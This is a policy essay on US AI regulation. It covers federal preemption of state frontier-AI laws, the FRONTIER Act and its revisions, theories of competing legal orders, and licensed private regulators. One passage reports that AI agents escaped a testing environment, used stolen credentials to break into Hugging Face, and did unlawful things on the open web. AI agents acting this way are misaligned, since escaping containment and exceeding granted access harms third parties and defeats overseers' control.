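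These figures assume that the regulators make their mistakes independently. If all three always decide alike, the chance of getting the needed safeguard returns to 70 percent and the chance of a needless restriction to 20 percent, the same as with one regulator. If they follow a single decision half the time and decide separately the other half, the chances would be about 84 percent and 34 percent. Correlation of this kind reduces the benefit and the harm of overlap in the same proportion, but the public still pays the full cost of the extra offices.

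The American rules share much of their wording, so a mistake in one is likely to appear in the others. If 10^26 operations is too high a threshold, for example, California, New York and Illinois will all miss the same dangerous models. IAPP's *A view from DC* found the frontier provisions of a federal draft from June 2026 "scoped remarkably similar" to all three states' rules. Utah's bill used the same threshold. A legislature that copies this text adds almost no protection against a mistake in it. Illinois's yearly audit adds more, because California and New York do not require one.

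Enforcement is probably less correlated. The attorney general of Illinois answers to different voters from the US Attorney General and can sue when the federal government will not. But elections can shift many offices to the same party at once. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats gained attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas that month. State enforcers will also rely on much the same reports from developers, so a report that misleads one will probably mislead the rest.

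Supporters of overlap often claim that state laws are too alike to burden anyone and that several states protect the public better than one authority, but the first claim weakens the second. Identical laws cost little to follow, but they mostly just add enforcers. Congress could add enforcers under a single set of rules, as the FRONTIER Act would by letting state attorneys general sue under federal law. As introduced, though, the bill would take away states' power to correct a mistake in the rules themselves.

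### The Senate vote and the letters from the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed specifically at AI, with no federal rules to replace them. In the Senate, supporters of this moratorium renamed it a "temporary pause", exempted generally applicable laws, tied it to federal broadband money and offered to shorten it to five years. The Senate nevertheless voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the ten-year moratorium from the bill.

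The margin is weak evidence of support for overlap, because senators were rejecting a plan to override state laws without replacing them. The campaign for preemption continued, and by November congressional Republicans were trying to add a new version to the annual defence bill. Attorneys general from 36 states and territories objected, according to *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). Insurance Journal (2025) reports that New York's attorney general led the effort with colleagues from North Carolina, Utah and New Hampshire.

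The next attempt included federal rules. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who later introduced the FRONTIER Act, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that the draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not general laws or rules on what happens once a model is deployed.

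Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose the three-year freeze. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), they warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court against state measures. The worry is reasonable because a developer might have to retrain a model to comply with a rule that applies after deployment, such as a ban on chatbots encouraging self-harm, and could then argue that the state was regulating development. Fiefia, who signed the letter, has said that "three years is a lifetime in AI". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but judged that, as written, its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

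The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, narrowed the preemption to risk disclosure, outside checks and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office described this as matching preemption to the functions the bill itself takes on, which is close to what Bullock had recommended in 2025. But the bill set no end date for the preemption. If the federal rules on those three subjects proved too weak, states could not add stronger ones until Congress amended the act.

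The attorneys general wrote again in September 2026, after AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped a testing environment in July and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a large online repository for AI models. Anthropic and Meta then acknowledged that their own agents had also done dangerous and unlawful things on the open web. ABC Color's *Veinticinco estados de EE.UU. instan al Congreso a regular la IA* (2026) lists 26 signatories, from 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) includes among their demands expert federal oversight of safety testing and a government-led response to incidents, with findings made public. They also wanted Congress to prohibit preemption and let state officials enforce both federal and state protections, according to the law firm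 Crowell & Moring (2026).

The September letter's signatories said that they were trying to hold the laboratories accountable under existing state law, but that federal oversight was urgently needed to prevent future disasters. They wanted a federal regulator while keeping their own powers. Officials can be expected to defend their own authority, so the letters are better evidence of how hard preemption will be to pass than of how much good state regulation does. A disaster that a state prevented after Washington declined to act would be better evidence of that good, but the state frontier laws are too new to have much of a record.

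### Trahan's revision of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a section-by-section outline of a revised FRONTIER Act. It replaces the July bill's ceiling with what she calls "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. If the federal incident-reporting deadline stayed at 72 hours, it would override California's ordinary 15-day deadline, but a state that required a report within 24 hours could keep its rule.

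Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November. According to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico, the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build its own successors largely without people. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

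She would still need Republican votes. Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and President Trump could veto the bill. If nothing passes, the states keep their current powers, while companies get no relief from state rules. State officials therefore have little reason to accept a limit on those rules in exchange for a federal law.

A court ruling could change that. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that existing federal law overrides a state act like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

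### Which law is "more protective"?

Floor preemption is simple when two rules differ only in a number, such as a reporting deadline, but most laws differ in several ways at once. A state might require incident reports within 24 hours but, like the three existing acts, not require a report when a model's weights are stolen unless somebody is hurt. The July bill allows 72 hours but covers every such theft, so the state's rule would give faster warning of some dangers but no warning of a theft that hurt nobody.

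Audits raise the same difficulty, since neither law is more protective in every case. Illinois's test is annual revenue above $500 million, while the July bill's depends mainly on spending at least $1 billion on AI over three years. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent only $700 million on AI over three years would need an audit in Illinois but not under the bill. One that had earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over the same period would need an audit only under the bill.

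Even penalties, which are all in dollars, cannot be put in a single order of severity. Illinois can fine a repeat offender up to $3 million per violation, while the federal maximum would be $1 million per violation per day. For a repeat violation lasting two days, the Illinois maximum is higher, at $3 million compared with $2 million. For one lasting 30 days, the federal maximum would be $30 million, ten times the Illinois maximum.

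Other differences, such as whistleblower protections and incident-reporting deadlines, have no common unit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers but allows more time for incident reports.

The answer also depends on whether a court compares individual clauses or whole acts. If it compares clauses, a developer is subject to the strictest deadline, the broadest coverage and the heaviest penalty found anywhere in the country, a combination no legislature voted for. If it compares whole acts, a strong audit rule could be overridden because the rest of its act is weak, or it could keep several weak clauses in force.

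Courts could make these comparisons whenever a developer or the Justice Department sued, but judges in different states might disagree for years. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could decide faster and more consistently. But the Secretary of Commerce would appoint this official, and President Trump's 2025 order told the Secretary to list "onerous" state laws. If the Under Secretary decided, a state would need the federal regulator's permission to act as its backup.

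Under the Clean Air Act, California first decides whether its vehicle emission standards are, taken together, at least as protective as the federal ones, and the federal agency can reject that finding only if it is arbitrary. A similar rule for AI would keep the state independent as a backup regulator, though a state will nearly always find its own law protective enough. Emission standards are also easier to compare than AI rules, because engineers can measure emissions.

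Congress could avoid most of the problem by not ranking laws. At the December debate, Butler suggested that a strong federal law could set a common standard, with ordinary conflict preemption displacing state law where it conflicts with the federal one. California's 15-day deadline would remain in force, but a developer that reported to both governments within 72 hours would meet it. The only remaining burden would be the extra filing, which Congress could remove by having states accept a copy of the federal report. Compared with this arrangement, a "more protective" test would mainly remove weaker duplicate laws, and it would lead to lawsuits over which laws count as weaker.

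### The objection that a floor keeps the patchwork

Companies that want one set of rules gain little from a floor, because every state can still add to it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz have called for national standards instead of separate state rules. In May 2026, the trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, arguing that it risked fragmenting regulation, but he signed it.

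At the December debate, Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, objected that states may define AI products differently, and that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He said smaller businesses would bear especially heavy costs, and some services might leave the strictest states. For Schruers, the goal was a harmonised approach across the country, and preemption was not an end in itself.

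The redundancy arithmetic supports part of this. Each additional state that can set rules stricter than the floor adds another chance of a needless restriction, and a developer with one model for the whole country would have to follow that restriction everywhere.

Supporters of a floor reply that Congress can prevent most of the divergence by setting the floor high. Butler wants federal lawmakers to match the strongest protections that states have enacted. The Center for American Progress (2025) argues that the floor should include bans on the most dangerous uses of AI. Butler also says there is no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing laws, and Bullock found in November 2025 that the state AI laws then in effect placed no significant burden on developers.

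Neither point settles the matter. A company may be able to comply with a rule that is still wasteful, and Bullock was writing before any of the three frontier acts had taken effect. But Schruers's examples don't show a problem with frontier safety rules, because age checks and costs to small businesses have little to do with training the largest models. So far, the three acts differ mainly in their deadlines, their registration rules and Illinois's audit requirement.

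The stricter the federal floor, the less states could add to it. If Congress required incident reports within 24 hours and a yearly audit of every large developer, New York and Illinois would have little left to add on either subject. If Congress allowed 15 days and required no audit, both states would exceed the federal standard from the day it took effect. Companies that care most about uniformity would therefore do better under a strict floor than a lenient one.

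## The case for legal orders that compete for subjects

Whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling, a developer will still have to obey the governments of the places where it offers its models. A small group of economists and legal theorists questions that link between law and territory. Some of them think people could choose their courts and police as they choose a bank or an insurer, without moving house. Most of this work predates modern AI and deals with burglary, broken contracts and city services.

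### Four ideas with overlapping names

In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren wrote about American metropolitan areas, where cities, counties and special districts often govern the same people. Reformers saw this as chaos and wanted to merge the local governments into one. As Ostrom recalled in *Polycentricity* (1972), the three replied that overlapping agencies may offer different services, so nobody should presume that overlap is wasteful. The FBI, for example, does not necessarily duplicate the work of local police. The three scholars expected such a system to work well if each government covered roughly the area its services affected, and if the governments cooperated where all would gain and had some way to settle their conflicts.

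Ostrom later thought that the 1961 paper had neglected the general system of rules within which these governments deal with one another. In his 1972 account, no office has an ultimate monopoly of legitimate force, but every office is subject to an enforceable constitution. Michael McGinnis, summarising the same tradition, lists an overarching system of law among the features of polycentric governance. Polycentric government in this sense is close to the overlapping regulation that American states already practise. A resident who prefers another city's services usually has to move there.

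The economists Bruno Frey and Reiner Eichenberger proposed "functional, overlapping, competing jurisdictions", governments that each perform a particular function. Frey's *A Utopia?* explains that their territory would vary and that none would have a monopoly over it. Two households on one street could belong to different school governments. The proposal keeps public authority but changes how people come under it.

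Legal pluralism, by contrast, is usually a term for describing legal arrangements, not recommending them. Merry (1988), in *Legal Pluralism*, presents the legal scholar John Griffiths's distinction between two uses of the term. Social scientists use it when a group lives with legal orders that do not belong to a single system, while lawyers use it when one sovereign applies different bodies of law to different groups, as colonial governments did. Merry warns that the social scientists' definition may be so broad that it includes every form of social control. *Reconstruction of Transnational Legal Pluralism and Law's Foundations* applies the term to the European Union, where national and Union law intertwine. A developer that answers to both California and the European Union is already subject to several legal orders.

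Polycentric law is an ideal in which providers of law compete for subscribers in the same place and no government has authority over them. Randy Barnett, an American law professor and former prosecutor, has worked out one of the most detailed versions.

### Barnett's polycentric constitutional order

Barnett rejects what he calls the Power Principle, which requires "one agency per unit of geography". In *The Structure of Liberty* (1998), he proposes two rules to replace it, which Kinsella (1999) quotes in *Knowledge, Calculation, Conflict, and Law*. The nonconfiscation principle bars courts and law-enforcement agencies from taking their income by force and requires them to contract with the people they serve. The competition principle bars them from using force to put competitors out of business. Together the rules would abolish taxation and territorial monopoly.

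Barnett argues that competing legal orders would make better use of scattered knowledge and would restrain self-interest and the abuse of power. He also makes a simpler argument in Barnett (1996), *Pursuing Justice in a Free Society*, a partial reprint of a 1986 article. People who want to escape their country's courts have to give up friends, family and often a career, so the courts can become very bad before many people go. If people could change courts without emigrating, they would leave much sooner. Barnett compares this to American corporate law, where a company can reincorporate in another state without moving its assets.

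The order has no legislature in the ordinary sense. Judges develop the rules case by case. Fleming notes in *The Parsimony of Libertarianism* that they supplement these rules with codes written by outside bodies such as the American Law Institute, a private organisation of lawyers, judges and professors. According to Mayer's (2000) review of *The Structure of Liberty*, each law-enforcement agency chooses which body of law to enforce. Barnett expects courts to be consistent partly because they could sell their written opinions to lawyers, who would pay only for opinions that help them predict later rulings.

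Private court companies and independent judges would hear cases for a fee. Most would hire separate police companies to enforce their judgments, because a firm that is good at weighing evidence has no special skill at finding and seizing property. An enforcement company would be liable for imposing a wrong judgment, which would give it a reason to avoid careless judges. Wrongdoers would pay their victims restitution, including legal costs. Those who could not or would not pay would work under supervision until they had cleared the debt.

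Joining a legal order would be much like buying health insurance. A subscriber would pay a monthly fee and, when a dispute arose, use a lawyer and court on the insurer's approved list. Others might pay case by case or get police protection through the owner of a road or park. To leave, a subscriber would stop paying and sign up elsewhere.

Bove (1999), in a book note on *The Structure of Liberty*, admires Barnett's reasoning but finds it hard to imagine any group of people agreeing to his system of competing courts. Barnett himself thinks a society would need broad agreement on basic liberal rights before it could adopt such a system. This is a large concession, because the courts' most important rules would then come from a consensus that competition did not create.

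### A dispute between two subscribers

Suppose a baker subscribes to Court A and a courier to Court B. The courier's van skids on ice and does $20,000 of damage to the bakery. Court A's law makes drivers pay for any damage they cause, while Court B's makes them pay only if they were careless.

If both parties had subscribed to A, A would order the courier to pay. Because they did not, the case depends on an agreement that A and B made in advance about which court hears such disputes and whose law it applies. Barnett points out that states and nations already answer these questions through the conflict of laws, a body of rules that no higher authority imposed. But those rules often depend on where an event happened, and location cannot decide between two courts that serve the same street.

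Suppose the agreement sends claims to the defendant's court. Court B finds that the courier drove carefully and awards nothing. The baker then persuades Court A to hear the case too, and A awards the full $20,000. In Barnett's imagined world, court companies belong to a convention under which a third court can hear an appeal when two disagree. If the third court sides with the baker and adds $5,000 for legal costs, the courier owes $25,000. B's enforcement company has good reason to collect the money, since A's company might otherwise refuse to enforce B's judgments.

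Extended conflict seems unlikely, because the companies will meet again and $25,000 is not worth a fight. But the third court had to pick one law, and the courier must pay under a rule from a court he did not choose. People who sign a contract can name a court and its law beforehand, but between strangers who belong to different orders, the outcome depends on the convention. An individual subscriber would have little more influence over the convention than a citizen has over a treaty.

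### Would one enforcer take over?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a similar market in protection and argued that it would turn into something close to a state. Suppose two protective associations disagree about a case and fight. If one usually wins, the loser's clients will switch to the winner. If each wins near its own base, clients will move or switch until each association has a territory. If the two associations are evenly matched, the damage from repeated fighting will lead them to accept a common court of appeal, which makes them parts of one system.

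In each case, nearly everyone in an area ends up under a single system for settling disputes, although nobody planned a monopoly. The dominant association can then forbid outsiders to enforce their claims against its clients by methods it considers unreliable. Nozick thought it would owe those outsiders protection in return, which would complete its change into a minimal state.

The argument depends on protection being different from most other goods. A small protection company is worth much less to its clients if a larger rival can defeat it, whereas a small bakery's bread is just as nourishing if a larger bakery opens next door.

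Barnett answers worries of this kind with a story about a worst case. In the story, TopCops, an enforcement company with about a third of the national market, merges with Justice, Inc., one of the largest court companies. Justice, Inc. begins to favour TopCops and its subscribers. Rival companies stop accepting Justice, Inc. as the only court in a dispute, appeal its conflicting decisions to a third court and refuse to enforce them. Justice, Inc.'s costs rise and subscribers leave. Journalists then discover that organised criminals have infiltrated TopCops. The rivals offer free protection to any subscriber whom TopCops threatens, and within six months of the start of the affair both companies are out of business.

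Barnett's story plausibly explains how a cheating company could fail, but he chose the numbers. He gave the honest companies about two-thirds of the market and doesn't explain what they could do against a company with 80 percent. TopCops and its allies also refused to recognise their subscribers' resignations once the crisis had begun, so the right to leave was least secure when subscribers had the strongest reason to use it.

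TopCops's rivals succeeded by acting together through the convention that linked their courts, and TopCops collapsed after breaking with it. The convention then announced that it would no longer recognise any court created or bought by an enforcement company, which is a general rule for the whole industry. Nozick could fairly say that this is his third outcome, a federation that has become the final authority.

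Barnett reasonably answers that nations make treaties and accept international tribunals without forming a world state, and that few people think the risk of war between them justifies a single world government. A convention of court companies would also have no power to tax. But the comparison works only if a company can leave the convention and survive, as a country can leave a treaty. If leaving would ruin the company, the convention has much of a monopoly's power even if it never uses force against a competitor.

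### The cost of violence

Barnett also argues that private enforcers would have less reason to fight than governments, which can tax and conscript. If a company had 100,000 subscribers who each paid $500 a year, a $10 million fight would cost each subscriber $100, a fifth of the yearly fee. Many would switch to a company that settled its disputes, and outside investors could quickly finance new competitors.

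This makes fights over ordinary judgments unlikely. But a company might still consider $10 million well spent if it hopes that winning one fight will deter future challengers. The calculation also omits people who live near the fighting. If a gun battle between two companies does $30 million of damage to shops that subscribe to neither, the companies' fees won't reflect that cost until someone wins a judgment and collects it. Fleming finds in Barnett's theory a fear of state power but no matching fear of private power, which the victims of such a battle would also have reason to fear.

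### Medieval courts as a model

Barnett takes much of his historical evidence from medieval Europe, following the legal historian Harold Berman. A serf might run to a town court for protection against his master, a vassal to the king's court against his lord, and a cleric to a church court against the king. Merchants had their own courts, which competed with the royal ones. On this account, people had some freedom because no single court system controlled them completely.

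Mayer doubts that the courts competed very much. In medieval England, royal courts applied the common law, local courts applied custom and church courts applied canon law. Their jurisdictions were fairly distinct, so the kind of case usually determined which court heard it. A litigant has much less choice among courts with different tasks than among courts that will hear the same claim.

The medieval courts also broke Barnett's ground rules. Kings taxed their subjects, the church collected compulsory tithes, and serfs never subscribed to their lords' courts. The period is therefore good evidence that several legal systems can share a territory for centuries and that a rival court can sometimes protect the weak. It does little to show that courts could fund themselves through voluntary fees or that enforcers without a ruler behind them would keep the peace.

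Law & Liberty's *Harold Berman's Revolution* raises a further doubt about reviving such a system. Church courts' authority was firm because the church had power over most people's spiritual lives. Many Americans now feel little attachment even to their own state, and they would presumably feel even less attachment to a company that ran courts.

Private arbitration is a more modern example, since businesses often choose an arbitrator instead of a government court. But Mayer cites the legal scholar Richard Epstein, who observed that much private enforcement succeeds because public enforcement backs it. A company that loses an arbitration may pay because it expects a state court to force it to. Barnett mentions diamond traders, whose judges can rely on social pressure alone. Those traders want to keep doing business with one another, but a software company and a stranger harmed by its product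 may have no business relationship to protect.

### People who joined neither order

Anyone who defends a legal order that depends on contracts has to explain its power over people who signed nothing. Barnett answers that a court may use force against someone who violated another person's rights, whether or not the violator accepted the court's jurisdiction. Kinsella welcomes this, because many advocates of private law seem to believe that an agency could only ostracise an aggressor who had never consented.

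Mayer asks how anyone knows that the accused person violated a right. Barnett says the process is fair if everyone may choose a reputable legal system and take part in any case against them, even if some people decline. Mayer replies that a county could defend a property tax in the same way, since the taxpayer had a right to vote. Barnett's order offers more choice than the county, because a person can change courts without moving. But if an accused person refuses every court, some court will still judge the case and may send enforcers to collect, and its authority is then compulsory, much like a state's.

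Victims who never joined the wrongdoer's legal order are in an even harder position. As a severe test, suppose a frontier AI developer subscribes to a lenient legal order and releases a model with weak safeguards. A criminal uses the model to attack hospitals and power stations, causing $200 billion of harm to people who have no contract with the developer or its legal order. Under Barnett's principles, the victims could sue for restitution in their own courts, but they would first have to persuade a court that the developer, and not only the criminal, had violated their rights. Courts in different legal orders might disagree about that.

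Victims who clearly won their case would still bear most of the loss if the developer had only $20 billion to pay. This limit also weakens the developer's reason to take care beforehand. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 1,000 each year, the expected harm is $200 million a year, but the developer expects to pay only $20 million. A safeguard that removes the risk for $50 million a year would be well worth the money for the public, but it would cost the developer more than it expects to save. Restitution also does nothing for a victim who has died.

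Stopping the release in advance would be difficult. According to Kinsella, Barnett would allow preventive imprisonment only of people who have communicated a threat to others through past crimes proved beyond reasonable doubt. A developer with no criminal record would not meet that test. Kinsella considers the limit too strict and would treat even a first threat as a kind of assault, but a careless developer makes no such threat.

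A defender of competing legal orders could add a rule that a developer violates other people's rights by imposing a grave risk on them, unless it can pay for the harm. The developer would then have to buy insurance or post a bond before release. An insurer that judged the risk correctly would charge at least $200 million a year for full cover, and the developer could save most of that by spending $50 million on the safeguard. Because Barnett already permits force against people who never consented, he could allow a court to enforce this rule against a developer outside the court's legal order.

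Insurance would not solve everything. Nobody can reliably tell whether the chance of such an attack is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the fair premium differs a hundredfold between the two. An insurer might also be unable to pay $200 billion. For the worst risks, potential victims would need a right to stop the release, and somebody would have to pay for a case on behalf of millions of people who had not yet been harmed. The nonconfiscation principle rules out a tax for that purpose, and most of those people would be tempted to let others pay.

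The legal orders would also have to agree on how much risk is too much. If one allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster and another only 1 in a million, and either could stop a release, the stricter one would govern everybody, including people who had subscribed elsewhere. If neither could stop a release approved by the other, a developer could choose the most lenient order and expose people outside it to the risk. The orders would therefore need a shared threshold and a court whose rulings on it bind them all. Both would apply even to people who had joined no order, much like the general system of rules that Ostrom thought a polycentric system needs. Private bodies could still compete to check whether developers met the threshold, but they could do roughly the same if a government set the threshold and licensed them to apply it.

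## The case for licensed private regulators

A government could set one limit on acceptable risk and license private bodies to work out how developers should meet it. The best-known plan of this kind is *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. It proposes that government license several competing private regulators and require each AI company to hire one. An early version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), argues that the plan differs from self-regulation because the government, not the regulated company, determines the outcomes. Clark has a stake in the plan because Anthropic would also have to hire a regulator.

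### From outcome to revocation

Hadfield and Clark use red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, as their example for frontier models. The aim is to stop models from helping people make biological weapons.

The government begins by stating an outcome, without saying how anyone should test for it. For example, Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, suggests that a model must not raise the risk of a non-state group developing a bioweapon above the level existing non-AI tools already create.

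The government licenses private regulators whose methods achieve the outcome it has set. Because there is no settled measure of the risk, Hadfield and Clark would leave the first licensing decisions to a panel of experts, who would judge whether an applicant's tests justify high confidence in a model. The experts could add specific metrics as they learned more.

Every frontier developer must sign a contract with a licensed private regulator by a date the government announces. Developers compare the regulators on cost and efficiency and can switch later. Hadfield and Clark do not want the regulators to compete on how much safety they deliver, because each must meet the government's standard to keep its licence.

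The chosen regulator turns the outcome into detailed requirements, tests the developer's models and can impose fines. A developer in good standing with its private regulator is also in good standing with the government. The government audits the private regulators. It can suspend or restrict a regulator's licence, or revoke it, in which case the regulator loses all its clients.

American stockbrokers already answer to a private regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules and can fine or expel firms. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve those rules. But FINRA has no competitor. Hadfield wants several private regulators, partly because a government can more credibly threaten to close one when its clients can switch to another.

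Auditing by outcome works best when bad outcomes are common. With self-driving cars, a government could compare the accident rates of the fleets under each private regulator. Bioweapon attacks are too rare for this. Suppose one regulator's clients create a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack each year and another's create a 1 in 100 chance. The first group would have a 99 percent chance of going ten years without an attack, and the second about 90 percent, so the government would probably see a clean record from both. It would have to judge the quality of the regulators' tests instead, which takes much of the expertise that the private regulators were supposed to supply. Hadfield and Clark's expert group could do this, but it would be much like a small public regulator.

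### What a central regulator would lack

Hadfield and Clark object to a central regulator mainly because it would not know enough to write good technical rules. Officials could learn about cars by buying and crashing them, and about drugs by reading the published science, but most knowledge about frontier models is held by the companies that build them. Governments have therefore left the details to industry standards bodies. Hadfield and Clark call the result a democratic deficit, because private engineers end up deciding how much risk or bias the public should accept. The standards may not contain the missing detail either. Under one international standard, companies are to set objectives such as fairness but decide for themselves what fairness requires.

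China has shown that a government can get detailed tests written quickly. A standard there calls for at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those put to it. Hadfield and Clark reply that the effect of such rules on the quality and cost of models is unknown. They also think only private investment will produce the new tools that regulators need, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems. They offer little direct evidence for their forecast that public agencies will not produce these tools.

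Dean Ball, a policy researcher, objects to giving one regulator a monopoly. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and other organised professions, and that a single general regulator would give them all one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down. He also expects a public agency to adopt new technology slowly and Congress to underfund it, as Congress has underfunded the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips. Developers might also be reluctant to share commercial secrets with an agency that could use them in an enforcement case. Ball concedes that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes have hired capable staff.

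Under Ball's plan, the professions could still lobby one public body, the commission that licenses the private regulators. To make lobbying less rewarding, Ball would deny the commission broad power to write rules and have it judge applicants almost entirely on technical ability.

### Ball's optional version

Hadfield and Clark would make every developer hire a private regulator, but Ball would make this optional. Under Ball's proposal, a developer that opts in must meet the safety and security standards of a licensed private body, which audits it once a year. In return, if a customer misuses the developer's model and harms someone, the victim cannot sue the developer in tort, the area of law that covers compensation for wrongful injury.

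The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection also never covers harm from the developer's own use of its models. OpenAI would probably have remained liable for the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, since its own agents carried it out.

Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners do not compensate victims when a customer uses it for fraud. Ball adds that only about half the money awarded in American tort cases reaches victims, against an estimated 85 percent under the federal programme for people injured by vaccines. The difference in payouts is a good argument for a compensation fund, but Ball does not propose one. If criminals used a certified model to steal $1,000 from each of 10,000 people, the victims could normally seek their $10 million only from the criminals. Ball suggests some milder versions of the proposal, such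 as ending the protection from liability for incidents that cause more than $500 million in property damage.

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, has turned the plan into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* likewise describes an opt-in system, and calls the private bodies IVOs, the FRONTIER Act's name for its licensed assessors. California's SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from tort claims, failed in 2026. Connecticut's new AI law creates a pilot in which the state may approve up to five IVOs, whose certificates would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark's plan because it would require the largest developers to retain an IVO.

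### Paying private regulators to be vigilant

Catching dangerous behaviour costs a private regulator money, and its clients may not welcome the effort. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a mathematical model to study how a government could make that effort worthwhile for the regulator.

The model has 50 AI companies, 50 private regulators and one government. The companies race to bring a new capability to market. In the main example, a company that skips safety work develops the capability 50 percent faster but runs a 60 percent risk of disaster. Each company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when it sees that its regulator is diligent. A diligent regulator pays 1 unit more than a lax one and catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while a lax regulator never does. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of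 a safe one.

Bova and colleagues compared two ways for the government to pay regulators. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. A "vigilant" incentive pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back from any that miss an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2 units, the regulators' profits are as follows:

| What companies do | Bounty, diligent regulator | Bounty, lax regulator | Vigilant, diligent regulator | Vigilant, lax regulator |
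|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a diligent regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why. Companies behave well under a diligent regulator, so the regulator catches nobody and collects no bounty, however large. It loses 1 unit and soon gives up. Under the vigilant incentive, the same regulator keeps its payment and earns 0.2, while a lax one has to return the money. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of diligence.

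Bova and colleagues then simulated regulators and companies that copy their more successful peers. Bounties left companies about as reckless as they would have been without regulators. Vigilant incentives made many regulators diligent, but not all, because a lax regulator earns more than a diligent one once every company is safe (top row). Some regulators then relax, and some companies start to cut corners again.

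The simulation also compared this market with a government that regulates companies directly and detects unsafe behaviour equally well. The government prevented more recklessness, but it also slowed companies down when faster development would have benefited society. Private regulators interfered less in those cases because diligence was unprofitable. Bova and colleagues conclude that the market strikes a better balance when nobody knows how large the risks are. But they also find that needless restriction matters little once AI can do enough harm to outsiders. The model therefore gives much less reason to prefer private regulators to a public one for catastrophic risks.

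The vigilant incentive depends on the strong assumption that the government can discover what a private regulator missed. If it could not, it would never take any money back, and every regulator would earn more by being lax. The government would therefore need its own experts monitoring AI companies. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this and describe private and public regulation as complements.

Bova and colleagues' model also assigns a regulator to each company, so no company can shop for a lenient one, and it leaves out collusion. They expect that in a real market companies would pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably. Other formal work has not addressed these omissions. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) gives a test for whether a rule can drive out companies that break it without driving out those that comply, when the companies know more about their models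 than the regulator does. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) leaves competition between regulatory agencies to future research.

### Choosing and paying the assessor

According to AI Frontiers, a key design flaw is that developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. An assessor that fails its clients' models may soon lose those clients.

Letting developers choose their regulator would weaken protection even if every regulator were honest. In the earlier example, three regulators each have a 70 percent chance of requiring a needed safeguard and a 20 percent chance of imposing a needless restriction. If all three were public authorities, the developer would have to satisfy the strictest. If the developer could instead find out what each would require and hire the least demanding, it would have to adopt the safeguard only if all three would require it. The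 chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34.3 percent, about half the chance with a single regulator. The chance of a needless restriction would also fall, from 20 percent with a single regulator to 0.8 percent.

Credit ratings are the best-known example of this problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage-backed securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. Hadfield and Clark instead blame the agencies' immunity from liability for their errors and the lack of formal government oversight. The agencies were both paid by the banks and free of formal oversight, so it is impossible to tell from the crisis which did more damage.

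Hadfield and Clark also discuss Boeing's 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems, so Boeing was not choosing a lenient assessor. But the case shows a risk in the proposed remedy. The agency had the legal power to oversee Boeing, yet its oversight was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had reported before the crashes.

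Hadfield thinks that companies are no more likely to capture private regulators than public ones, and perhaps less likely. A private regulator that cheats can lose its whole business, its rivals have a reason to expose it, and its budget does not depend on politicians. This argument holds only if the government will revoke licences, and Hadfield acknowledges that the model depends entirely on the government's ability to regulate the regulators.

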